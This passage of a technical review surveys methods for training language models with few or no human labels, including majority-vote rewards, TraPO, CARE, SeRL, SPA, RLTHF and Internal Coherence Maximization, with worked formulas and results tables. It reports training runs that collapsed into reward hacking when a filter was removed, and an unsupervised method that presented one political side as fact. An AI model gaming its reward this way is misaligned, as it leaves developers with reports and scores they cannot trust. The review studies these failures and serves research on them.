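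### Using labelled problems to select unlabelled ones

A developer can also train on labelled and unlabelled problems together. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *TraPO* that simply mixing them barely helped. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled problems, adding 3,000 unlabelled ones with an entropy reward raised accuracy by 0.6 points.

A rough calculation shows why a few gold labels may not prevent collapse either. Let $f$ be the share of problems with gold labels, $a$ the model's accuracy and $c$ the average share of rollouts that match the vote. A model that gives every problem the same wrong answer earns about $1-f$ on average, while ordinary attempts earn $fa + (1-f)c$. Ordinary attempts earn more only if

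$$f > \frac{1-c}{1-c+a}$$

With $a = 0.4$ and $c = 0.6$, at least half of the problems would need gold labels for ordinary attempts to earn as much as the constant answer. If only a quarter have them, the constant answer earns 0.75 and ordinary attempts earn 0.55. This calculation compares only total rewards, so it can't be used to predict whether training would find the constant answer.

TraPO uses the labelled problems to decide which votes to trust. In each pass through the data, it records the share of rollouts that match the gold label, or the vote if there is no gold label. These shares form a trajectory $\mathbf{T}_u$ for each unlabelled problem, which the method compares with the average trajectory $\bar{\mathbf{T}}$ of the trusted problems:

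$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{T}_u \cdot \bar{\mathbf{T}}}{\lVert\mathbf{T}_u\rVert\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf{T}}\rVert}$$

At first, only the labelled problems are trusted. An unlabelled problem joins them if its similarity is among the highest or exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the trusted problems have average shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 over three successive passes. An unlabelled problem with shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 has a similarity of 0.999, while one whose share falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then 0.2 has a similarity of 0.72. The formula gives the same score whether the rollouts increasingly agree on a right answer or a wrong one.

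A warm-up period makes the comparison more informative. The model first trains only on labelled problems, so any rise in agreement among its rollouts on an unlabelled problem comes from what it learned from gold labels. Once the unlabelled problem enters training, the reward itself pushes the rollouts to agree, so rising agreement is much weaker evidence of learning from the labels.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The two middle rows follow from the margins that Yang and colleagues report.

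| Training | Labelled problems | Unlabelled problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best label-free method | 0 | 45,000 | 38.3% |
| Gold labels only | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4% |
| Best simple mixture | 1,000 | 3,000 | 40.0% |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% |

Training on 1,000 problems with gold labels worked slightly better than training on 45,000 problems without labels. The unlabelled problems helped only when TraPO selected which ones to use, in which case they added 3.2 points.

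With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, TraPO also beat a model trained with gold labels on all 45,000. A correct vote gives the same reward as a gold label, so the votes can't explain this advantage. It might come from a better selection of problems, or from poor tuning of the fully labelled run. The model used here also gained more than 20 points from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments, so these results need to be repeated on another model.

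### Choosing which answers to buy

TraPO starts with a fixed set of labels, whereas Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) choose which labels are worth paying for during training in *When Self-Belief Misleads*.

The researchers first tested whether wrong majority votes cause collapse. Three Qwen3 models trained on DAPO with majority votes deteriorated, as in earlier experiments, but performance stayed stable when they used gold labels to leave out every problem with a wrong vote. Leaving out these problems, like using stored labels, also removes the incentive to give the same answer to every problem. This method is only a diagnostic test because it needs a gold label for every problem.

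To measure how much damage a wrong vote does, they compare the GRPO advantages under the gold label, $A$, with those under the vote, $\tilde A$:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

In the earlier example of eight rollouts, where the wrong answer, 12, outvotes the correct answer, 15, the gap is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If the vote had been right, the gap would be zero. If none of the rollouts had been correct, every gold advantage would be zero and the gap would be 2.8. The measure therefore favours labelling problems that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong.

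Computing the gap requires the correct answer, so the method, called CARE, predicts the gap before requesting a human label. One small neural network estimates the chance that the majority vote is right, using the model's internal activations, response lengths and the distribution of answers. A second network estimates how many of the rollouts outside the majority are correct, which is the only unknown needed to calculate the gap when the vote is wrong. CARE then trains on the votes with the highest estimated chance of being right, requests human labels where the predicted gap is largest, and drops the remaining problems. Each human label also provides training data for the two networks.

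Wang and colleagues let CARE obtain human labels for 20% of the problems in each batch. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for two Qwen3 base models, and on logic puzzles for the larger model.

| Training | Gold labels | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Logic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 14.7% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| Votes | 0% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 9.4% |
| Votes, random purchases | 20% | 32.2% | 35.5% | 10.5% |
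| Votes, purchases with the largest true gap | 20% | 35.0% | 39.5% | 82.9% |
| CARE | 20% | 37.1% | 43.6% | 91.0% |
| Gold labels | 100% | 41.1% | 44.6% | 92.7% |

Adding human labels for randomly chosen answers had almost no benefit. On mathematics, it raised one model's score by 0.2 points and lowered the other's by one point. Labeling the answers with the largest true gap worked much better, especially on the puzzles, but this is impractical because it requires every gold label in advance.

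CARE did better still. It also drops doubtful problems, which random purchasing does not, and this seems to matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues trained the other methods only on the purchased answers, without the problems labeled by voting, every method improved, which means the votes had been cancelling out some of the benefit of the purchased answers.

Removing CARE's trusted votes lowered accuracy on mathematics for all three Qwen3 models. But when the smallest model trained on the puzzles, the researchers set the share of trusted votes to zero, and CARE still reached 21.0%, compared with 20.9% for full gold labels. All the labels in that run came from the 20% budget, and self-consistency only helped choose which gold answers to request.

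The 20% figure is a share of visits to problems. Two passes through DAPO's 17,398 problems make about 34,800 visits, so about 7,000 of them can use a human answer. If the second pass uses answers to different problems than the first, people would have to label up to 40% of the collection. CARE also took less computation. On eight GPUs, the 4-billion-parameter model trained in 22.2 hours, compared with 28.7 hours with full gold labels, mainly because the fully supervised model learned to write longer responses.

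### Loops that write their own problems

So far, people have supplied all the problems. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with 500 problems from MATH, without their answers, and has the model write the rest. At each training step, the model writes new problems based on a few examples from the original 500 and its own recent problems. A program removes near-copies, problems that mention pictures or graphs, unusually long or short problems, and problems on which the rollouts agree too much or too little. The remaining problems get majority-vote rewards.

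The agreement filter provides some protection against collapse. If the model answered 1 to everything, its rollouts would agree completely on every new problem, and the filter would reject all of those problems. Training would then stop, but the filter would not have penalised the model's earlier drift toward that answer. Fang and colleagues found that removing the filter led to reward hacking.

They compared SeRL with reinforcement learning on 7,500 labelled MATH problems. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

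| Model | Before | Gold labels | SeRL, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.6% | 49.7% | 48.6% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.2% | 74.8% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 75.8% |

After one round of training, SeRL was 1.1 points behind gold labels on Llama and 0.6 points behind on Qwen. It had overtaken them on both models by the third round, but the gold-label run lasted only one round. Gold labels gained only three problems out of 500 on Qwen, so the two methods can hardly be distinguished there on MATH-500. The Llama result is more encouraging, because accuracy rose in every round without an answer key.

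R-Zero starts with no training problems. It targets problems on which the solver is about 50% confident, which is sensible for learning but poor for accurate labels. Ma and Zhang's figures for contest problems imply that when fewer than five of eight fresh rollouts matched the voted answer, that answer was wrong about 64% of the time. R-Zero therefore looks for problems close to the level of agreement at which votes become unreliable.

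Label accuracy could fall from round to round without any change in average agreement. As the solver improves, the writer must produce harder problems to keep the solver's confidence near 50%. If the solver's errors on those problems cluster around one answer, more of the majority votes will be wrong. Newly written problems have no answer key, so a developer can measure label accuracy only by having someone else solve a sample. A sample of 100 problems would estimate accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. A few human labels per round might be more useful for this check than as training data.

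*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, which uses human examples to guide the problems R-Zero generates. The problem-writing model sees a few human-written examples, and the solver trains on medium-difficulty problems from both human and synthetic sources. This should help keep the problems close to those people care about, but the votes on synthetic problems can still be wrong.

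Test scores can't show whether the labels stay accurate, because scores can rise even as the labels get worse. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies a similar loop to models that process images, again with no external data. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, accuracy on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five. But He and colleagues' model also improved for a time while almost all its labels were wrong.

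### Spreading a few preference labels

Preferences require a different signal, because two good replies need not share a final answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, or SPA, started with 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, 3.3% of its 60,000. They trained a version of Mistral-7B on these pairs with DPO, then used the trained model to label new pairs in three rounds:

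1. The current model writes two responses to each new prompt.
2. A program computes how much more likely each response is under the current model than under the model before any preference training.
3. The response with the larger increase becomes the chosen one, and the other becomes the rejected one.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, using softer labels for the 10% of pairs that look least certain.

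In symbols, the estimated chance that the first response is better is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose preference training raises the log-probability of one response from −210 to −200 and that of a second from −155 to −150. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives a probability of $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, that the first is preferred to the second, even though the second is far more likely under the current model.

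This signal is intrinsic because it comes from the model's own probabilities, but it does not measure agreement across samples. It carries whatever the model learned from the seed labels over to new responses. When Kim and colleagues used the current model's likelihood alone, the second round raised the win rate only from 11.9% to 12.4%. When they compared that likelihood with the initial model's, the win rate reached 19.6%.

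These win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test that compares a model's responses with GPT-4's. The next table shows how the result after two rounds of SPA depended on the number of seed labels. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long responses.

| Seed labels | DPO on the seed, win rate | SPA, win rate | DPO, length-controlled | SPA, length-controlled |
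|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5.5% | 11.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| 1.7% | 5.5% | 13.7% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 3.3% | 7.7% | 19.9% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 23.8% | 11.4% | 18.5% |

SPA got more out of a small seed set of human labels, and adding seed labels kept improving the result. After three rounds with 3.3% of UltraFeedback's labels, it scored 21.1%, compared with 10.0% for Zephyr-7B-β, which used the same base model and all the labels. The gap was much smaller after controlling for length, with scores of 15.4% and 11.8%. Longer responses probably explain much of the gap that disappeared. The judging formula adds up changes over every token, so a long response can score higher than a short one even if the average change per token is the same.

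Kim and colleagues describe the seed labels as human annotations, but they come from UltraFeedback, whose full title includes the phrase "Scaled AI Feedback". Language models therefore supplied the training labels as well as the test scores. SPA shows that a model can extend a small set of judgements to many new responses, but not how many human judgements would be needed.

### Two variations on the same idea

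Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, used the same 2,000 seed pairs and added protection against errors in the labels the model generates. They treated training as a game between the model and an opponent. The model is trained to widen the score gaps between chosen and rejected responses, while the opponent can shift the distribution of those gaps by an average distance of up to $\varepsilon$ to make the loss as large as possible. Training minimizes this worst-case loss.

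Their Mistral-7B model had a length-controlled win rate of 24.4%, compared with 15.4% for SPA. With $\varepsilon = 0$, which removes the opponent, the rate was still 19.8%, so about half of the advantage over SPA came from other differences between the two setups. Their model scored lower than SPA on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (6.68 against 6.94).

The theory does not fully explain the other half. If the opponent can shift the gaps without limits on their range, a result that Chu and colleagues cite implies that the worst case equals the ordinary DPO objective minus $\varepsilon$. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which model is best, so the robust method and ordinary DPO then have the same solution. Any benefit must come from the practical version, which restricts the range and replaces the loss with a few straight segments. That version is sensitive to its settings.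 Increasing the number of segments from six to seven lowered the length-controlled win rate from 23.2% to 19.1%.

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, use a certainty signal instead. They start with 3,000 preference pairs, sample up to five reasoning chains for each query, and score each chain by

$$S = -H_{\text{final}} + \lambda\,\bar{H}_{\text{top}}$$

Here $H_{\text{final}}$ is the entropy at the final answer and $\bar{H}_{\text{top}}$ is the average entropy of the most uncertain tokens in the chain. Unlike the certainty rewards that suppressed words such as "wait", this score rewards uncertain choices during the reasoning as well as a confident final answer. A confident but wrong answer can still score well.

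Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with GEM on 3,000 pairs predicted UltraFeedback's preferences with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for DPO. GEM's average over three preference tests was 12.7 points lower with 500 pairs than with 3,000, assuming both results use the same average, so the method still depended heavily on labels. On medical questions, GEM's choices matched the labeled preferences 78.2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues describe this as agreement with experts, but they also say the labels came from "experts or heuristic signals". Their text and table differ on which of the two main baselines did better on this test.

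### When a stronger model labels first

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports matching full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human labels. This is a different kind of saving, because OpenAI's GPT-4o first labels the whole dataset. A reward model then learns from those labels. The method reverses GPT-4o's choices on the pairs where the reward model's scores conflict with them most, and people check the pairs with the next strongest conflict. The next reward model trains on the corrected pairs and on the labels that appear most likely to be right.

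On HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, accuracy at predicting those judgements rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with 6% human labels. On TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% human labels.

Xu and colleagues also tested what the human labels added. The table shows accuracy after five rounds on a quarter of the data. Accuracy started at about 75% on both datasets.

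| Training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels added without other changes | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Human labels repeated four times, doubtful AI labels left out | 87.7% | 83.7% |

By the fifth round, people had labelled 20% of this quarter, but simply adding those labels to the rest had almost no effect. The result closely matches those from TraPO and CARE, although the task and the source of the other labels differ. A few correct labels have little influence while many wrong ones remain in the training data.

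### Information, stability or format

A small set of human labels could improve a model by supplying new information, preventing collapse or teaching the expected format. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one cannot separate these effects. Qwen3-4B-Base started at 31.2% on MATH-500 in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but the same model scored 71.2% in the Co-rewarding experiments. Much of any improvement over the lower score probably comes from learning the format.

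Training on the model's own votes, without gold labels, already corrects much of the format, so it is a better baseline for judging what a small set of human labels adds. CARE beat this baseline on mathematics by 5.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 7.1 points with an 8-billion-parameter model. Preventing a late collapse should not account for much of this advantage either, because Wang and colleagues define their goal as the performance of the best checkpoint. The gold labels probably taught the model something, though leaving out bad votes also contributed.

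SeRL's seed contains no answers, so it can supply only topics, style and difficulty. Part of SeRL's benefit seems to come from teaching the model to present answers in a form the grader can read. Llama's accuracy on TabMWP, a set of problems about tables, rose from 46.4% to 68.4% after one round of SeRL and to 69.9% after training on MATH with gold labels. The similar gains on a different kind of problem suggest that both runs taught this formatting.

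SPA's win rate kept rising as the number of seed labels grew from 500 to 6,000, which suggests that the model learned something from them about what the judge prefers. If the labels had only fixed the format or kept training stable, their benefit should have leveled off once there were enough to do that. What the model learned could still be quite simple, such as that the judge prefers longer replies.

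Chu and colleagues tested the value of their seed labels more directly by reversing 25% of them and repeating the training. If each correct label carries one bit, random reversals at this rate reduce the information to about 0.19 bits per label. Mistral's length-controlled win rate fell from 26.9% to 19.7%, as we would expect if the information mattered, but Llama's rose from 33.3% to 43.7%. Chu and colleagues attribute the rise to regularisation, meaning that the noise kept the model from fitting the small set of seed labels too closely. The rise could also reflect large differences between runs, so the experiment would need to be repeated with several random seeds to support either explanation.

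The ScPO run that mixed gold labels with votes is similarly ambiguous, because it also had extra problems. A cleaner experiment would train three copies of a model on the same problems for the same number of steps. The first copy would train on the correct seed labels, the second on the same labels randomly reassigned among the seed problems, and the third on votes alone, using the seed only to choose when to stop. If the first copy did no better than the third, the seed's main value would be in preventing collapse. If the first did no better than the second, the correct answers would have added little.

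## Replacing human preference judgements

Bedtime stories have no final answers to count, but a developer can ask a model many times which of two stories is better and take the majority answer. With only two options, though, every wrong vote goes to the same story instead of being split among many answers. If a model picks the worse story 60% of the time, a majority vote over 64 judgements picks it about 95% of the time.

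Methods for preferences therefore use agreement between a model's judgements on different pairs instead, or between its current judgements and those from earlier in training. Unlike SPA in the previous section, the methods below start with no preference labels.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) starts from the idea that a pretrained model has already learned concepts such as helpfulness from human text, so training only has to bring them out. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searches for true or false labels that fit together. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the labelled claims or puts them in its prompt as worked examples.

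Let $D$ be a set of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label after reading all the other labelled claims:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

This is close to the coherence that Qiu and colleagues analyse, except that each label is predicted from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The second quantity counts contradictions, with $c = 1$ when two labels conflict and 0 otherwise:

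$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j), \qquad U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Under the rules behind $c$, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, and neither can two different answers to the same mathematics problem. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$ and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

They illustrate the score with four claims:

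1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. Only four of the 16 possible labellings satisfy both rules. The example has no numbers, so the probabilities below are invented to show how the score behaves at $\alpha = 50$.

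| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | $\alpha\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row is the sensible labelling, and it beats the other two rows that contain no contradictions. The second row follows the rule "more harmful" just as strictly. The first row is more probable than the second only because the model understands the word "harmless".

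The last row has the highest score of all. Labels that are all the same are easy to predict, and the two contradictions, each counted twice, cost only four points. Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ alone did leave many contradictions, so their search repairs them as it goes:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label. Unlabelled claims that are logically related to labelled ones get priority.
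3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way to label the conflicting pair and keep the one with the highest $U$.
5. Calculate the change in score, $\Delta$. Keep the new labels if $\Delta$ is positive, and otherwise keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.
6. Repeat with a lower temperature $T$, which makes the search more selective.

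At step $n$ the temperature is $10/(1 + 0.99\ln n)$, with a floor of 0.01. Every new claim adds a negative term to $\mathcal{P}$, so the score often falls even when the label is right. If the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and the other labels become no easier to predict, the score falls by 5.3. The search would keep that label 59% of the time at the first step, but less than 2% of the time at step 1,000. A label with a probability of 0.99 would still be kept 67% of the time at step 1,000. The search therefore tends to keep labels the model is confident in and reject more of the others.

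### Results on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three kinds of claim: whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception is true (TruthfulQA), whether a worked solution is correct (GSM8K), and which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on about 2,000 to 2,600 labels from each source. The GSM8K results are for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the others are for the 70-billion-parameter model.

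| Source of training labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | |
| One person per pair | | | 65.5% |
| Majority of ten labels from GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |

Only Alpaca involves preferences, and ICM beat human labels on it by 2.5 points. The correct answers on its test set are the majority verdicts of four people, while each training label came from one person. A model that already has a rough idea of what most people like could well predict a majority better after ICM than after training on noisier individual verdicts. This is a real result about a shared standard of helpfulness, but it doesn't show that ICM can predict what any one of the four people wanted.

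ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. Labels that follow one rule are easier to learn from, presumably even when the rule is slightly wrong.

On one task, ICM did much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it identified the man's about 80% of the time, as did a model given gold labels. Five recruited annotators averaged 60%. This supports the hope that a model can label things that people can't, although here the correct answers were already known because the bloggers had reported their gender.

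### How much simpler methods achieve

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, investigated which parts of ICM matter. Their simplest alternative puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Another, bootstrapping, uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. On the same datasets, they measured how much each method closed the gap between an unaided model and one given gold labels.

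| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping, with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of the accuracy it reached with several gold-labelled examples. A random label contains no information about what people prefer, so the example must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it faced. Random rewards on mathematics raise the same difficulty, because matching gold labels is not a very demanding test when a meaningless signal recovers most of the gain.

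These results used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, gold labels gained roughly another ten points. The simple methods either gained less, in most cases nothing, or collapsed to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, but bootstrapping still did not benefit from the extra data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size. Their explanation is that large sets of labels teach a model something new, while small ones mostly bring out what it already has.

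They also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were right, and other researchers reported similar problems. However, one of Wen's coauthors had independently replicated the original findings with a different model and different code. The search also takes a lot of compute, because every step requires a new prediction for each labelled claim. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four large GPUs, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

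The TruthfulQA result has a more basic problem. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for that dataset came from the gold labels: two answers to a question had to get the same label whenever their gold labels matched. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the dataset marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all as wrong. Under the rule, these four answers must be either all true or all false. They can't all be true, so the rule nearly reveals their gold labels.

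### A chat assistant trained without preference labels

The most ambitious test of ICM used Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, where many of the paper's authors worked. Wen and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with a faster version of the algorithm, which splits the pairs into groups, fine-tunes a model on all but one group, and uses that model to relabel the remaining one. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the standard Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train a separate assistant over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction following.

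The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, by a factor of 2.5 on the chat tests.

Another of Anthropic's reward models, built on Claude 4 Opus, scored the assistants' replies to prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. No people compared the two assistants. If Opus and Sonnet rate replies by similar standards, the scorer would tend to favour an assistant trained on those standards. A blind comparison by users would settle this.

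RewardBench tested the reward models more directly, because it specifies which response in each pair is better. For Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 ICM-labelled pairs scored 79%, beating the one trained on 512 human labels. When both had 5,000 pairs, human labels did better on average. On two hard parts of the test, where most reward models did little better than chance, the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. For the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was slightly ahead. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to win again once models are superhuman at the tasks in question, but here it lost its lead in moving from Haiku to the stronger Sonnet.

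The paper's main claim weakened accordingly. In the first version, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku that won 60% of its comparisons with a human-supervised counterpart, again as judged by an Anthropic reward model. In the later version, they used the stronger Sonnet and claimed only that the assistant matched its counterpart.

### The objection from salience

A deeper objection applies even if the search works perfectly. It runs as follows:

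1. ICM gives a high score to any set of labels that follows a rule the model can infer and contains no contradictions.
2. Many rules meet that standard. The labels could track what is true, what most people believe, or what a particular political party would say.
3. Apart from the wording of the claims, nothing in the score refers to the rule that the developer wants.
4. The search will therefore settle on the most salient rule, meaning the one that the model most readily picks up and continues.

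If so, ICM finds what people want only when that is already the most salient rule in the data. The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third leaves some room for a reply because wording does matter. The first two rows of the toy example differ only in the word "harmless". The strength of that reply depends on how far wording can steer a model away from a more salient rule.

Wen and colleagues designed a task to be impossible for ICM. They imagined a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, generated pairs in which exactly one poem did, and asked Llama 70B only which poem was better. As expected, ICM did no better than guessing. The result shows that ICM can recover a preference only if that preference is already in the model or the prompt.

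An earlier method gives a cleaner theoretical result. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns a question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read the model's internal activations for each statement and output a probability $p$ that the statement is true. No labels are involved. The loss asks only that the two probabilities add up to one and that the probe be confident:

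$$\mathcal{L} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this loss cannot single out truth. For any yes-or-no feature $h$ of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q, a probe that outputs $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero. A probe for the letter q therefore has the same loss as a perfect probe for truth. The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them.

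The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, then showed that training does find them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more natural test, the researchers added a sentence saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

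Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same weakness, because predicting human text requires a model to represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability fixes the problem, and ICM did beat CCS by 90.9% to 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 68.0% to 53.0% on Alpaca. But neither dataset includes a character like Alice, whose beliefs a method could find instead of the truth. The right answer is already salient in both, so ICM's better results there don't answer the objection.

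### Tests with competing rules

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added some of the missing distractions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Because ICM needed so much compute, they used bootstrapping instead, along with CCS and several other probes.

They first gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong, in prompts where a character agreed with one of them at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. Accuracy fell more when the distraction was likely to be more salient to the model. This experiment tested only labelling. The next section covers whether training on such labels makes a model more sycophantic.

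The result was starker for political statements, each of which had a label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Every method tracked political leaning when the prompt was about it, but when the prompt was about accuracy, all except one family of combined probes still tracked political leaning more closely. On a set of online comments, most methods detected toxicity even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness. Bootstrapping was the exception, which is some evidence that a method based on prompting can respond to wording where a probe does not.

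Real data may also be imbalanced. The researchers trained the methods on sequences of computer commands that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and measured the chance that a safe sequence would score higher than a malicious one. With 99% or 100% safe data, no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. For Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task reached 0.87. But some probes for mathematics worked as well as usual even when every solution in the training data was wrong.

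In the last test, which is the most relevant to preferences, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would score the opinions near the middle of its scale. If a method is equally confident about both, the mathematics accounts for half of the spread in its scores, and this share was no higher than 60% for any unsupervised method. In a shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they add that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

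So on a question people disagree about, the method took one side and reported it as fact. This mixture of tasks is artificial, and none of these experiments ran ICM itself. Still, ICM rewards the kind of confident, predictable labels that bootstrapping tends to produce, so it probably has the same problem. Combining several probes, or adding a few labelled examples of an easier task, helped in some cases but not in others, and a developer without labels for the target task couldn't tell whether it had helped.

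### Models that judge their own responses

ICM assigns its labels before the final round of training. In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model judges new responses in each round. It writes several responses to a prompt, then scores them when prompted to act as a judge. It trains with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and the updated model starts the next round.

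The gains did not last in smaller models. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two Llama models of about 7 billion parameters on 3,400 human-written examples, then ran two rounds of self-rewarding. Models of this size judge responses poorly when prompted, so they ranked responses by how much training had raised their probability, as SPA does. The table gives average accuracy on five question-answering tests. The two models started at 80.2% and 49.4%.

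| Source of rankings | Llama-3, round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| The model, with CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| External reward model, helped by gold labels | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

CREAM makes training less confident when the model's rankings are unstable. The current model and the one from the previous round each rank five responses to every prompt. Kendall's $\tau$ compares the rankings: it is the share of response pairs that both put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average of $(\tau + 1)/2$ over all prompts gives a consistency rate $C$, which sets the weight on each direction of the preference:

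$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-, y^+)$$

Five responses form ten pairs. If the rankings agree on eight and differ on two, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8. The loss is then lowest when the model assigns an 80% chance to $y^+$ being better, whereas ordinary DPO would keep pushing that probability towards 100%. At $C = 0.5$, the model learns to treat the two responses as equally good.

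Wang and colleagues motivate this with pairs of equally good responses, where forcing a choice only adds noise. But the algorithm averages $C$ over the whole dataset, so close and obvious choices get the same weight, and CREAM only adjusts how strongly each round trains. This adjustment seems to help, since a fixed value chosen by hand did worse on Llama-3, scoring 81.3% after the second round.

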